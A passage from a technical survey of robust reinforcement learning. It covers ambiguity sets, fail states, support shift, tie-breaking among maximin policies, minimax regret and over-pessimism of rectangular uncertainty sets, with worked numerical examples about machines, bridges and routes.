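If the set contains the true model $P^*$, the worst-case return is a lower limit on the true return, as with the confidence regions of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, and the worst-case catastrophe probability is an upper limit on the true one:

$$R(\pi,P^*)\ge\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P),\qquad \mathbb P^{\pi,P^*}(\text{catastrophe})\le\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb P^{\pi,P}(\text{catastrophe}).$$

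Both guarantees hold for every policy at once, so they also hold for a policy that the planner picks after seeing the data. If the constructed set contains $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantees hold with at least that probability. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, give the guarantee about return as a main reason for using robust models.

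The likelihood region for the hazard has this property with $\delta=0.05$. Whatever the true hazard is, the chance that a favourable log puts the upper limit below it is at most one in twenty. This also holds for logs with breakdowns. The radius has to be larger when there are more than two possible next states.

A KL ball can exclude the true model much more often than its confidence level suggests. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* gives a standard large-sample approximation for the radius, which for two outcomes, 300 observations and 95% confidence is 3.84/600, or 0.0064. If the true hazard is 0.001, the log contains no catastrophe 74% of the time, and the KL ball around such a log never contains the true model. A set designed to contain the true model 95% of the time would therefore do so at most 26% of the time.

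The guarantee also has to hold for all state-action pairs at once. Derman and colleagues describe a common method that divides the permitted error probability equally among the pairs. With 1,000 pairs and 300 clean visits to each, the largest hazard in the likelihood region rises from 0.0099 to 0.032. The increase is modest because the radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

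In the remaining 5% of cases, the guarantee does not limit how far the true hazard can exceed the largest one in the set. Farhat and colleagues cite experiments in which robust policies also do better in environments outside the set, but this is only a tendency.

The guarantee also assumes that the log comes from the system the agent will face. A likelihood region shrinks as the log grows. After 30,000 clean steps, the largest hazard it contains is 0.0001, even if all 30,000 came from a new machine and the agent will run an old one. A total variation ball with a fixed radius does not shrink, so it is a better choice when the main worry is a difference between training and deployment, but data from the training system cannot show how large the radius should be.

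### Disasters missing from the list of states

Every model in an ambiguity set assigns probabilities to the same list of states. If the only states are Working and Broken, no model in the set can represent a fire that destroys the factory, even if the set includes every possible distribution over those two states. If fires can happen, the true model is not in the set, so the coverage guarantee does not help.

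A designer can add one state to cover everything the other states leave out. Lu and colleagues do this in a model of a warehouse that orders stock to meet uncertain demand. The ordinary states are the possible stock levels, down to a limit on unfilled orders. The added state stands for anything below that limit, which they describe as "exceptional operating regimes" that the model does not represent explicitly. Once the warehouse enters that state, it never leaves and earns zero reward. An ordinary day's reward is 1 minus the ratio of that day's cost to an upper limit on daily cost.

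Whether the exceptional state can cover unknown disasters depends on whether the designer puts the ambiguity set around the distribution of demand or the distribution of next states. Suppose that the warehouse has 100 units after ordering, daily demand is at most 20, and the limit on unfilled orders is 10. No change in the distribution of demand can push the warehouse past its limit in one day, so a total variation ball around that distribution contains no model in which this happens. Lu and colleagues instead use a ball around the distribution of next states, which they prove contains every model that the demand ball produces. This larger ball also contains models in which the full warehouse enters the exceptional state overnight with probability $\rho$. Demand could not cause this, but a fire or a flood whose cause nobody modelled could. Whatever the cause, the warehouse then loses only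 its future rewards, so a designer who considers a fire much worse than a very expensive day has to scale the rewards to reflect that.

A Wasserstein ball falls between the two if the distance is the difference in stock levels. Suppose the exceptional state counts as a stock level of −11 and the radius is one unit. The probability of the exceptional state is then at most 1/100 if the estimate puts tomorrow's stock at 89, and at most 1/20 if it puts it at 9. A limit that rises as stock falls suits shortages but not fires, which are no more likely when the shelves are almost empty.

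### States the agent does not meet in training

An ambiguity set may contain a disaster that the agent has never experienced, so the agent must plan for it without data. Lu and colleagues call this problem support shift, meaning that states that matter in deployment may be unreachable in training. They study an agent that learns only by acting in the training environment and measure its regret, which is the gap between the best worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policy it used in each episode, summed over training.

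The example has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a bad state that gives 0. An episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the agent never leaves the good state. From the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$, but the agent does not know which is which. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius $\rho$, so in the worst model the agent moves from the good state to the bad state with probability $\rho$. Choosing the wrong action in the bad state lowers the worst-case return by $\rho(p-q)$.

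With $\rho=0.1$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the wrong action loses 0.04 per episode. The agent can't learn from training which action is right, so guessing loses 0.02 per episode on average, or 200 over 10,000 episodes. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and prove that, for any learning algorithm, there is a problem in which the regret is at least a constant times $\rho HK$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $K$ the number of episodes. The average regret per episode therefore does not fall towards zero as the agent gathers data, as it would in an ordinary learnable problem.

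The problem remains if the agent can reach the bad state in training but rarely does. Lu and colleagues note that an agent that enters it with probability $2^{-H}$ per step, where $H$ is the episode length, would still need exponentially many samples. For a 30-step episode, that probability is about one in a billion. They also report an error in an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues (2022) claiming that learning is efficient when every state is reachable in training. The designer can avoid the problem with a simulator that can be set to any state, or with a dataset that already covers the states that matter.

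*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) proves the same lower bound for games between several agents. Farhat and colleagues give another lower bound for games, in which the regret also grows with the number of combinations of actions the players can take, up to a limit set by the length of the game.

KL and chi-square balls avoid complete support shift because they exclude next states that have zero probability in training. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses an assumption that KL and chi-square sets satisfy automatically and total variation sets satisfy only with a further condition. Without this assumption, learning by interaction can require exponentially many samples. An efficient learning algorithm for a KL set is therefore efficient partly because the set excludes catastrophes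 that have zero probability in training. States that are rare in training can still make learning hard. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) constructs hard examples for all three kinds of set, using the ratio between how often the worst-case environment visits a state and how often the training environment does.

### Fail states

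Support shift does no harm in the machine example. An operator who has never seen a broken machine does not know what to do with one, but Broken pays 0 whatever the operator does. Lu and colleagues use this fact to make learning possible. For a total variation ball, the worst model takes probability $\rho$ away from the best next states and gives it to the worst state of all, so the worst-case average of the next value is

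$$(1-\rho)\,m+\rho\,\min_{s}V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the worst-case value of state $s$, and $m$ is the average of $V$ over the worst $1-\rho$ share of outcomes in training. The agent can estimate $m$ from training data. Only the second term involves states the agent may never have visited, and it needs to know only their lowest value.

The vanishing-minimal-value assumption sets that lowest value to zero, so the second term disappears. When no reward is negative, the easiest way to satisfy the assumption is to include a fail state, which is an absorbing state with zero reward. Panaganti and colleagues introduced fail states in 2022 to simplify the computation in RFQI, one of the algorithms in the *RobustRLlib* collection. The assumption of Lu and colleagues is slightly more general because it also covers a zero-reward state that the agent leaves with probability exactly $\rho$ in training.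 The worst model can reduce that probability to zero.

Under this assumption, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return after a number of episodes proportional to $\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With $H=100$ steps and a radius of $\rho=0.1$, this is a tenth as many episodes as for an ordinary MDP. A larger radius makes learning easier because the factor $1-\rho$ shortens the agent's planning horizon.

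Lu and colleagues and Zheng and Lin both note that adding a separate fail state to a model changes nothing in the training environment. It can, however, change the robust problem a great deal. If Working is the only state, a total variation ball contains only the model in which the machine keeps working, and maintaining it is worth 90. With a fail state and a radius of $\rho = 0.01$, the machine in the worst model breaks with probability 0.01 at every step, and maintaining it is worth 45.2. Adding the state therefore amounts to assuming that a catastrophe could follow any action in any state with probability up to $\rho$.

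Zheng and Lin defend the assumption with examples: soldiers risk their lives every day, hospital patients may die on any day, and a player can lose in any round of a computer game. In each case, people know the disaster in advance and cannot recover from it. The assumption also requires that no outcome is worse than the known disaster. Suppose a broken machine is worth 0 but an explosion is worth −500. With a radius of 0.01, a planner who takes 0 as the lowest value overstates the next value by 5 at each step. Adding a constant to every reward can raise the explosion's value to 0 without changing which policies are best, but the designer must then know how bad the worst disaster is.

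### Having to see the failure first

Cohen and Hutter (2020) object in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that the robust methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui assume transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere. Learning them everywhere requires exploration, which means observing every failure state that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

The objection is right for a KL ball around observed frequencies, which contains a breakdown only after the operator has seen one. It only partly applies to a likelihood region, which contains breakdowns that nobody has seen and, for an action that nobody has tried, every distribution over outcomes, including certain disaster. But the region narrows only through repeated trials. Showing with 95% confidence that a hazard is below $h$ takes about $3/h$ steps without a breakdown, or 30,000 steps for a hazard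 of 0.0001. If the true hazard is 0.001, those trials will almost certainly cause the breakdown.

Cohen and Hutter add that in a complex environment an agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. After a single visit without a breakdown, the likelihood region includes hazards of up to 0.95. A planner can narrow the set only by assuming that different states behave alike, and that assumption may be wrong for an unprecedented failure. Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that takes the worst case over complete models of the world instead of tables of transition probabilities, though their results also depend on the true world being among the models it considers.

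## When every policy looks catastrophic

An ambiguity set wide enough to include disasters nobody has seen may also include models in which no policy is safe. If every policy gets the lowest possible return in one of these models, all policies have the same worst-case return, and the planner has no reason to prefer a careful one. If the set only adds some danger to every action, worst-case returns still differ between policies, but the maximin policy can become more reckless as the assumed danger grows.

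### Exact ties

If the ambiguity set in the earlier driver example also contains a model in which a landslide has destroyed both roads, every trip in that model ends in catastrophe, with a return of 0. The worst-case return is then 0 for the long way, the shortcut, and the shortcut taken blindfolded, so all three are maximin policies. Comparing their worst-case probabilities of catastrophe doesn't help, because the probability is 1 for all three.

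If the driver can stay at home for a guaranteed return of 5, the tie disappears, and staying at home is the only maximin policy. Such ties therefore occur when no fallback is safe under every model, which is also when the formula for a large enough penalty fails. An agent may have another kind of fallback, such as handing control to a human mentor when its worst-case value is zero, as Cohen and Hutter propose.

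Policies can tie on the probability of catastrophe even without an event as drastic as a landslide. The likelihood regions from the previous section allow breakdowns under both maintenance and hard running, so over an unlimited run both policies have a worst-case breakdown probability of 1.

Abate and colleagues give a small example in which all policies tie on return. The agent starts in a state that pays nothing and wants to reach a second state that pays 1 per step. From the second state it falls back to the first half the time. In the first state it can choose action $a_1$, which reaches the second state with probability $\xi$, or action $a_2$, which reaches it with probability $2\xi$. The agent knows only that $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Write $q$ for the probability of reaching the second state under the chosen action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the two states satisfy

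$$V_1=0.9\,[\,qV_2+(1-q)V_1\,],\qquad V_2=1+0.9\,[\,0.5V_1+0.5V_2\,],$$

which gives

$$V_1=\frac{0.9\,q}{0.055+0.09\,q}.$$

In the worst model $\xi$ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, and every policy returns 0. A policy that always chooses $a_1$, one that always chooses $a_2$ and any random mixture of the two are therefore all maximin policies. But in the most favourable model, with $\xi=0.5$, always choosing $a_2$ is worth about 6.2 and always choosing $a_1$ is worth 4.5. For every $\xi$ above zero, $a_2$ is strictly better, and for very small $\xi$ it is worth almost twice as much. (A figure caption in the preprint names the policy that always chooses $a_1$ as the best one, which contradicts both the equations and the surrounding text.)

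Standard software does not distinguish between actions with the same worst case. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, on grids in which an agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but sometimes slips and stays where it is. The agent can make each move in two ways. The first has a fixed chance of slipping, and the second has a chance between some lower value and that fixed one. Their worst cases are identical, so the two tie, although the second is never worse and may be better. The order of the actions in the input file largely decided the policy. On a grid of 10,000 states, PRISM chose the second way in 85% of states when the file listed it first, and in 21% when the file listed it last.

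### Breaking ties with best-effort policies

Abate and colleagues propose a remedy that borrows an idea from game theory. One policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high under every model in the ambiguity set and higher under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They look for a policy that is both maximin and best-effort, and prove that one always exists when the worst model can be chosen separately for each state.

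Choosing such a policy never lowers the worst-case return. If a policy dominates a maximin policy, its return is at least as high under every model, so its worst-case return is at least as high too, and it is also a maximin policy. In the two-state example, always choosing $a_2$ dominates every other policy and is the only best-effort policy.

Their algorithm narrows the candidates in stages:

1. Find the maximin policies by robust value iteration. If there is only one, it is best-effort, and the search ends.
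2. Among the maximin policies, keep those with the highest return under the most favourable model. If only one remains, it is best-effort.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the remaining policies and find its least and most favourable models. Keep the policies that do best under those two models, then compare in each state how fast the value rises as the model starts to improve from the least favourable one. Keep the steepest, and break any remaining ties by a similar comparison at the most favourable model.

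The extra computation is small. On the largest PRISM grid, step 2 raised the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds, and the resulting policy chose the better action in every state. On another set of grids, comparing slopes gave the same result and added less than 10% to the running time.

This avoids arbitrary choice, but dominance compares returns, and a policy with a higher return can be more dangerous. In the driver's problem, both routes return 0 after the landslide, but in ordinary conditions the shortcut returns 9 and the long way returns 7.99. The shortcut therefore strictly dominates the long way, and a best-effort driver must take it, even though in ordinary conditions it is a hundred times more likely to end in catastrophe. An arbitrary tie-break would sometimes have chosen the long way.

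The designer can correct this by changing the reward. If the penalty for catastrophe exceeds about 10.2, the same threshold as in the problem without a landslide, the long way has a higher return in ordinary conditions and the same return after a landslide, so it dominates. Alternatively, the designer can set the return to 1 for a trip without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. One policy then dominates another if its probability of catastrophe is no higher under any model and lower under at least one.

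Step 2 of the algorithm has its own weakness, because it can choose a route by its best case even though the planner's aim is to prepare for the worst. Suppose the set contains a third model, with fog, in which the shortcut ends in catastrophe 90% of the time and the long way 1% of the time. The average returns in fog are 1 for the shortcut and 7.92 for the long way. The shortcut is better in ordinary conditions and the long way is better in fog, so neither dominates and both are best-effort. The algorithm breaks the tie under the most favourable model and takes the shortcut.

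The planner doesn't have to use the most favourable model, however. Abate and colleagues also prove that a maximin policy is best-effort if it is strictly better than all other maximin policies under at least one model in the set. The driver could break the tie with the fog model or the nominal model. The choice of model alone then determines which maximin policy the driver follows.

### Living as if there were no tomorrow

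The best-effort criterion breaks only exact ties in worst-case return. If the worst-case returns differ even slightly, there may be only one maximin policy and so no tie to break. Abate and colleagues list almost-maximin policies as a subject for future work.

Suppose an operator can either maintain a machine or run it hard, and cannot rule out any per-step probability of breakdown, up to 1, for either action. In the worst model the machine breaks after one step whatever the operator does, so the return is 0.9 for maintaining it and 1 for running it hard. Running it hard is therefore the only maximin policy, and the operator has chosen how to treat the machine for its whole future by comparing the rewards from a single step.

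The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about humanity in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a collapse of the vacuum that began in a distant galaxy long ago could reach Earth at any moment. Maximin would then recommend whatever brings the greatest benefit on the assumption that extinction is imminent, so everybody ought to start partying, which Bostrom considers implausible. His own rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok avoids the partying problem because a risk that no action can change lowers that probability in the same proportion for every action. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* criticises maxipok, arguing that many other interventions rival the reduction of existential risk in expected value.

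Bostrom's argument applies to maximin over a set that contains certain and immediate doom. Keeping the assumed danger small weakens the effect but does not remove it.

### A background risk at every step

The total variation balls of the previous section, combined with a fail state, contain a model in which every action leads to the fail state with an extra probability of $\rho$ at each step. The probability of surviving $H$ steps in that model is at most

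$$(1-\rho)^H,$$

whatever the policy. With $\rho=0.05$ and $H=100$, this is 0.6%. A radius that looks modest for one step therefore amounts to near-certain disaster over a hundred.

For the machine, take the original nominal hazards, 0 for maintenance and 0.005 for running hard. In the worst model each hazard rises by $\rho$. The worst-case returns are

$$\frac{0.9}{1-0.99\,(1-\rho)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{1-0.99\,(0.995-\rho)}.$$

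| $\rho$ | Maintaining | Running hard | Maximin policy | Best possible worst-case chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 66.9 | Maintain | 100% |
| 0.01 | 45.2 | 40.2 | Maintain | 37% |
| 0.03 | 22.7 | 22.4 | Maintain | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 15.1 | 15.5 | Run hard | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.8 | Run hard | 0.003% |

The choice reverses at a radius of about 0.035. An operator who trusts the nominal model maintains the machine, but one who worries much more about breakdowns runs it hard. If the nominal model is right, the machine breaks within 1,000 steps with probability 99.3% when run hard and never breaks when maintained.

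The reversal happens because the background risk makes the future worth less. Running hard adds 0.1 to the reward at each step and 0.005 to the chance of losing everything that comes later. When a working machine is worth 90, the extra hazard lowers the expected return by 0.99 × 0.005 × 90, or about 0.45 per step, far more than the 0.1 gained. The loss falls to about 0.075 when the machine is worth 15.1, so running hard is better. The gain and the loss are equal when the machine is worth about 20.2.

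Lu and colleagues prove a result that makes this limit general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and every state and action has a total variation ball of radius $\rho$ around it, the worst-case values of the best and the worst state differ by at most

$$\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}\;\le\;\min\{H,1/\rho\}.$$

In a 100-step problem without ambiguity, the difference in later return between the best and worst states can be as large as 100. With $\rho=0.05$ it is at most 19.9. An action that raises the chance of reaching the worst state by $\delta$ therefore loses at most $\delta/\rho$ in later return. For $\delta=0.005$ and $\rho=0.05$, this is 0.1, so at every step an agent will accept an extra 0.5 percentage points of risk of reaching the worst state in exchange for any immediate gain above 0.1. Doubling the radius $\rho$ halves this threshold.

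This inequality holds even without a fail state. With one, the worst-case average of the next value is $1-\rho$ times the quantity $m$ from the previous section. Lu and colleagues show that $m$ is itself a worst-case average, over a smaller set that contains only the models that make no next state more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as probable as the nominal model does. With $\rho=0.05$, this set can raise the known hazard of running hard from 0.005 to only about 0.0053, and it includes no disasters that the nominal model rules out. The factor $1-\rho$ therefore accounts for all the danger that the planner added as a precaution against unknown disasters. This factor is the same for every policy and works like a heavier discount. For the machine, it lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9405 and the average run length from 100 steps to about 17.

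The equivalence also holds in the other direction. A planner that uses the tamer set of models, with no fail state, and discounts rewards by 5% per step solves the same problem as a planner that does not discount but allows for a 5% chance of disaster at every step. They choose the same policies, even though the first would seem impatient and the second extremely cautious.

### Easier to learn, but indifferent

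The shortened horizon also reduces the data a learner needs, as in the bound of Lu and colleagues from the previous section. Their algorithm uses the shorter horizon by capping its value estimate for every state at $\min\{H,1/\rho\}$.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern for discounted problems when the learner can draw samples from a simulator for any state and action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a total variation radius of $\rho$, the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return is proportional to

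$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\,\frac1\rho\Big\},$$

up to logarithmic factors and for small enough $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can do substantially better. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.05$, this is about a fifth of what the ordinary problem needs. The robust problem is never harder to learn than the ordinary one under total variation. Under chi-square sets, which do not add the same risk of an unseen disaster to every action, the robust problem can be much harder. At a radius of about 1, Shi and colleagues found that the number of samples grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of the third.

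Lower data requirements help a learner who wants only a high worst-case return. But part of the reduction comes from the fact that errors about the distant future no longer matter. At $\rho=0.05$, the worst-case returns of the operator's two policies differ by only 0.4, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.5 may correctly output either policy, even though their returns under the nominal model differ by 23.

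### Why a longer horizon or a larger penalty may not help

Raising the discount factor does not restore maintenance here, as it did in the earlier example where discounting hid late breakdowns. Without discounting, the worst-case returns are $0.9/\rho$ for maintenance and $1/(0.005+\rho)$ for running hard. Running hard is better whenever $\rho$ exceeds 0.045, so at $\rho=0.05$ the operator runs the machine hard under every discount factor.

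A penalty does not fare much better. If a breakdown costs $C$ and there is no discounting, the two worst-case returns become

$$\frac{0.9}{\rho}-C\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{0.005+\rho}-C.$$

In the worst model the machine eventually breaks whatever the operator does, so every policy incurs the penalty exactly once, and even a penalty of a billion does not change the operator's choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has some effect, because maintenance delays the breakdown and a later penalty counts for less. The operator then maintains the machine if the penalty exceeds about 30.

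In runs of limited length, a few machines survive even in the worst model, so a large enough penalty can still change which policy is best. Without discounting and with $\rho=0.05$, the penalty must be at least 93 for a run of 100 steps and about 8,000 for a run of 200. The required penalty grows because the difference between the two survival probabilities shrinks almost to zero. A designer would expect a longer run to need a smaller penalty, since it gives more reason to look after the machine.

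The worst-case catastrophe probability still ranks the policies correctly in this example. Over 100 steps with $\rho=0.05$, it is 99.4% for maintenance and 99.7% for running hard. For any finite run in which survival is possible, a policy with a lower hazard still has a lower probability of a breakdown. The figures are useless as guarantees, though, and if a designer requires a worst-case probability of at most 10%, no policy qualifies.

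### Minimax regret

Another way to deal with doomed models is to stop holding unavoidable losses against a policy. The regret of a policy under a model is the difference between the best return that any policy can achieve under that model and the return of the policy itself:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,P)=\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P).$$

The minimax regret policy is the one whose largest regret over the ambiguity set is smallest. If some model gives every policy a return of 0, every policy has a regret of 0 under that model, so the model does not affect the choice.

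Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, adopted regret for this reason. They study an agent that faces an unknown MDP drawn from a distribution that an adversary chooses. If the agent maximizes worst-case return and the adversary is unrestricted, the adversary can choose problems in which all rewards are zero, which they call an absurd solution. In the two-state example of Abate and colleagues, minimax regret breaks the tie in favor of always choosing $a_2$, which has a regret of 0 for every $\xi$, while always choosing $a_1$ has a regret of up to about 1.7.

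Minimax regret can also undo the reversal in the machine example. Suppose the background hazard lies between 0 and 0.05 and is the same for both actions, because it comes from something the operator does not control, such as the power supply. Running hard has its largest regret, 23.1, when there is no background hazard. Maintaining has its largest regret, 0.4, when the background hazard is 0.05. The minimax-regret policy is therefore to maintain the machine, while the maximin policy is still to run it hard. Minimax regret also handles Bostrom's case. Even if the background hazard can be anything up to 1, the regret of maintenance never exceeds about 0.53, because the two actions' returns differ little when the hazard is high.

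The result depends on the link between the two hazards. If they can vary independently, as in the total variation balls above, the set includes a model in which maintenance has a hazard of 0.05 and running hard has none. The regret of maintaining is then 100 − 15.1 = 84.9. Running hard has its largest regret, 90 − 15.5 = 74.5, when maintenance has no hazard and running hard has a hazard of 0.055. Of the two fixed policies, running hard now has the lower maximum regret, because the set includes a model in which careful use breaks machines and rough use does not. An operator who considers that model absurd has to remove it from the set.

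A more basic objection is that minimax regret may accept avoidable catastrophes. Suppose a bold policy and a cautious one have the following returns, where 0 means catastrophe.

| Policy | Dangerous model | Mild model | Doomed model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Cautious | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without the doomed model, maximin chooses the cautious policy, whose worst-case return is 5, compared with 0 for the bold policy. Minimax regret chooses the bold policy, because its regret is only 5 when it ends in catastrophe under the dangerous model, while the cautious policy has a regret of 10 under the mild model. Allowing the agent to randomise does not remove the problem, since the lowest worst-case regret, 3.3, comes from choosing the bold policy two times in three.

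This mixture corresponds to a belief that gives probability 2/3 to the dangerous model, 1/3 to the mild model and zero to the doomed one, which is the adversary's best distribution here. Under this belief, both policies have an average return of 6.7. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for a finite set of models and a finite horizon, the smallest possible worst-case regret is the same whether the agent or the adversary moves first. Minimax regret thus behaves like an average over models, with weights that depend on what the agent could lose in each.

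With the doomed model in the set, the two policies tie under maximin, and the best-effort algorithm breaks the tie by comparing their returns under the most favourable model. The bold policy returns 20 there and the cautious one 10, so this algorithm also chooses the bold policy. Adding a model in which the agent's actions make no difference has changed the choice from cautious to bold.

A penalty for catastrophe can still change which policy minimax regret selects. If a catastrophe returns $-M$ instead of 0, every policy's regret under the doomed model remains 0, but the bold policy's regret under the dangerous model rises to $5+M$. Minimax regret therefore selects the cautious policy for any penalty above 5. Under maximin, the two policies stay tied at $-M$, however large the penalty.

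A designer can also apply regret to the probability of catastrophe instead of the return. In each model, a policy's avoidable probability of catastrophe is its catastrophe probability minus the lowest that any policy can achieve. For a machine with a shared background hazard, over 100 steps, the avoidable probability of a breakdown is 0 for maintenance under every model and up to 39 percentage points for running hard. On the driver's routes, it is 0 for the long way in all three models, and for the shortcut it is 9.9 points in ordinary conditions and 89 in fog. If the machine's two hazards can vary separately, the measure barely distinguishes the policies, because the largest avoidable probabilities are then 99.4 points for maintenance and 99.7 for running hard.

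Another drawback of regret is that the ranking of two policies can depend on a third that the agent does not choose. If the agent in the table gets an additional option that returns 12 under the dangerous model and 0 under the other two, the largest regrets become 12 for the bold policy, 10 for the cautious one and 20 for the new one. Among fixed policies, the minimax regret choice then switches from bold to cautious.

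Regret is also harder to compute. The best return under a model depends on all of its transition probabilities together, so a planner cannot find the worst model one state at a time, even if the ambiguity set is rectangular. The computation is harder still for policies that learn during a run, because the number of such policies grows exponentially with the run's length. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use approximate solutions in many cases. They report that the resulting policies were more robust than policies that started from a uniform distribution over the possible problems.

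## Overly cautious policies and the criteria meant to soften them

Worst-case planning can also reject useful, acceptably safe options. This happens mainly because a rectangular uncertainty set lets the worst model combine misfortunes that could never happen together, and because a set built from limited data is often far larger than the data require.

### Misfortunes that cannot happen together

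A courier's job requires crossing two old bridges. Exactly one has a weak span that gives way with probability 0.2, and nobody knows which. The return is 1 for arriving and 0 for a collapse, which is the catastrophe here. The courier can also refuse the job and get a certain return of 0.7.

A courier must cross two bridges, exactly one of which is weak. Whichever one it is, the courier arrives with probability 0.8, so accepting the job is better than refusing it under every possible model. A rectangular set has to let each bridge be weak or sound separately, so it also contains a model in which both are weak and the courier arrives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The maximin policy for that set is to refuse. Derman and colleagues give a similar example from chess, where a player who prepares for the worst reply in each position separately is preparing for positions that could not all occur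 in the same game.

The gap grows with the number of stages. If $k$ of $n$ bridges are weak and each weak one has hazard $h$, the true worst-case chance of arriving is $(1-h)^k$, while the rectangular set gives $(1-h)^n$. With 100 bridges, one of which has a hazard of 0.001, the true figure is 99.9% and the rectangular one is 90.5%. A courier who plans with the rectangular set would therefore turn down the job for a safe alternative worth 0.95.

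This caution does not always make the agent safer. Suppose the courier must choose between a road with 20 bridges, one of which has a hazard of 0.01, and a ferry that is known to sink one time in ten. The chance of arriving is 99% by road and 90% by ferry. Under the rectangular set, the road's worst case is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so the courier takes the ferry, which is ten times as dangerous. A planner who minimises the worst-case probability of catastrophe over the same set makes the same mistake, because the return here is the chance of arriving.

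Rectangularity does not make the worst case too pessimistic if a single model is the worst one at every state. For example, if both bridges came from the same builder, so that either both are weak or neither is, the true worst case is 0.64 and the rectangular set gives the same value. The rectangular set is too pessimistic when the worst case at one state rules out the worst case at another.

### Limiting how much can go wrong

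Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, proposed a direct remedy. Each state's parameters may still take any value in its set, but only a limited number of states may deviate from the nominal model. Grand-Clément describes a version in which the limit applies to each run. The planner adds a counter to the state, and the counter holds the number $b$ of deviations that the adversary has left. Write $\hat P$ for the nominal model and $V_b(s)$ for the value of state $s$ when $b$ deviations remain. Then

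$$V_b(s)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big[r+\gamma V_b(s')\big],\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r+\gamma V_{b-1}(s')\big]\Big\},$$

and when $b=0$ only the first term remains. At each step the adversary either keeps to the nominal model or uses up one deviation.

Suppose each of the two bridges has a nominal hazard of 0, and the adversary can raise the hazard to 0.2 at only one of them. Before the second bridge, the value is 0.8 if the adversary can still deviate and 1 if it cannot. Before the first bridge, the value is 0.8 whether the adversary deviates at once (0.8 × 1) or waits (1 × 0.8), so the courier takes the job. With a limit of $k$ deviations, the calculation covers $k+1$ copies of the state space, so a limit of three turns a problem with 10,000 states into one with 40,000.

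The limit can be chosen using a probability. If each of 20 bridges is weak with probability 0.05, independently of the others, at most three are weak in 98.4% of cases. A limit of three then guarantees an arrival chance of $0.99^3$, or 97%, compared with 82% for the rectangular set. Mannor and colleagues also give probabilistic guarantees for their model. The weak point of the bridge calculation is its assumption of independence. A flood that weakens every bridge at once is outside the set with three deviations but inside the rectangular one, and catastrophes often have a shared cause like this.

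The method also assumes that the agent can see when a deviation has occurred. In a modified version of the example, a weak first bridge has a hazard of 0.1, a weak second bridge has a hazard of 0.5, and the courier may stop between them for a return of 0.8. A courier who can tell whether the first bridge was the weak one can guarantee 0.8 by going on if it was and stopping if it was not. A courier who sees only that the first bridge held can guarantee at most 0.75, by going on with probability 1/6 and stopping otherwise. Grand-Clément calls this need for information an important limitation, since an agent normally observes the next state and not the probabilities that produced it.

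The same three researchers later extended the idea in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*. Their condition is that, whatever the agent has learned about the transition probabilities of the states it has visited, the set of possible transition probabilities for the other states is one of at most $k$ sets. A limit of $K$ deviations satisfies this with $k=K+1$. An ordinary rectangular set satisfies it with $k=1$, because learning about some states doesn't narrow the possibilities for others. The planner then solves a rectangular problem on at most $k$ times as many states. However, if the uncertainty set consists of 20 complete models, the agent's observations could leave any nonempty subset of them possible, so $k$ can be as large as $2^{20}-1$, which is more than a million.

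### What coupled sets cost to compute

The set in the courier's problem contains only two complete models. Badings and colleagues call problems with such finite sets multiple-environment MDPs. As in the earlier example with two models, the agent may need memory or randomisation. They note that one can always rewrite such a problem as a partially observable MDP, with the identity of the true model as a hidden part of the state. Computing optimal policies for partially observable MDPs is undecidable in general.

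The difficulty has a theoretical explanation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied which sets allow efficient planning. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, summarise the finding that, without restrictions on the rewards, the two rectangular kinds of set are essentially the only ones for which planning can always be done state by state.

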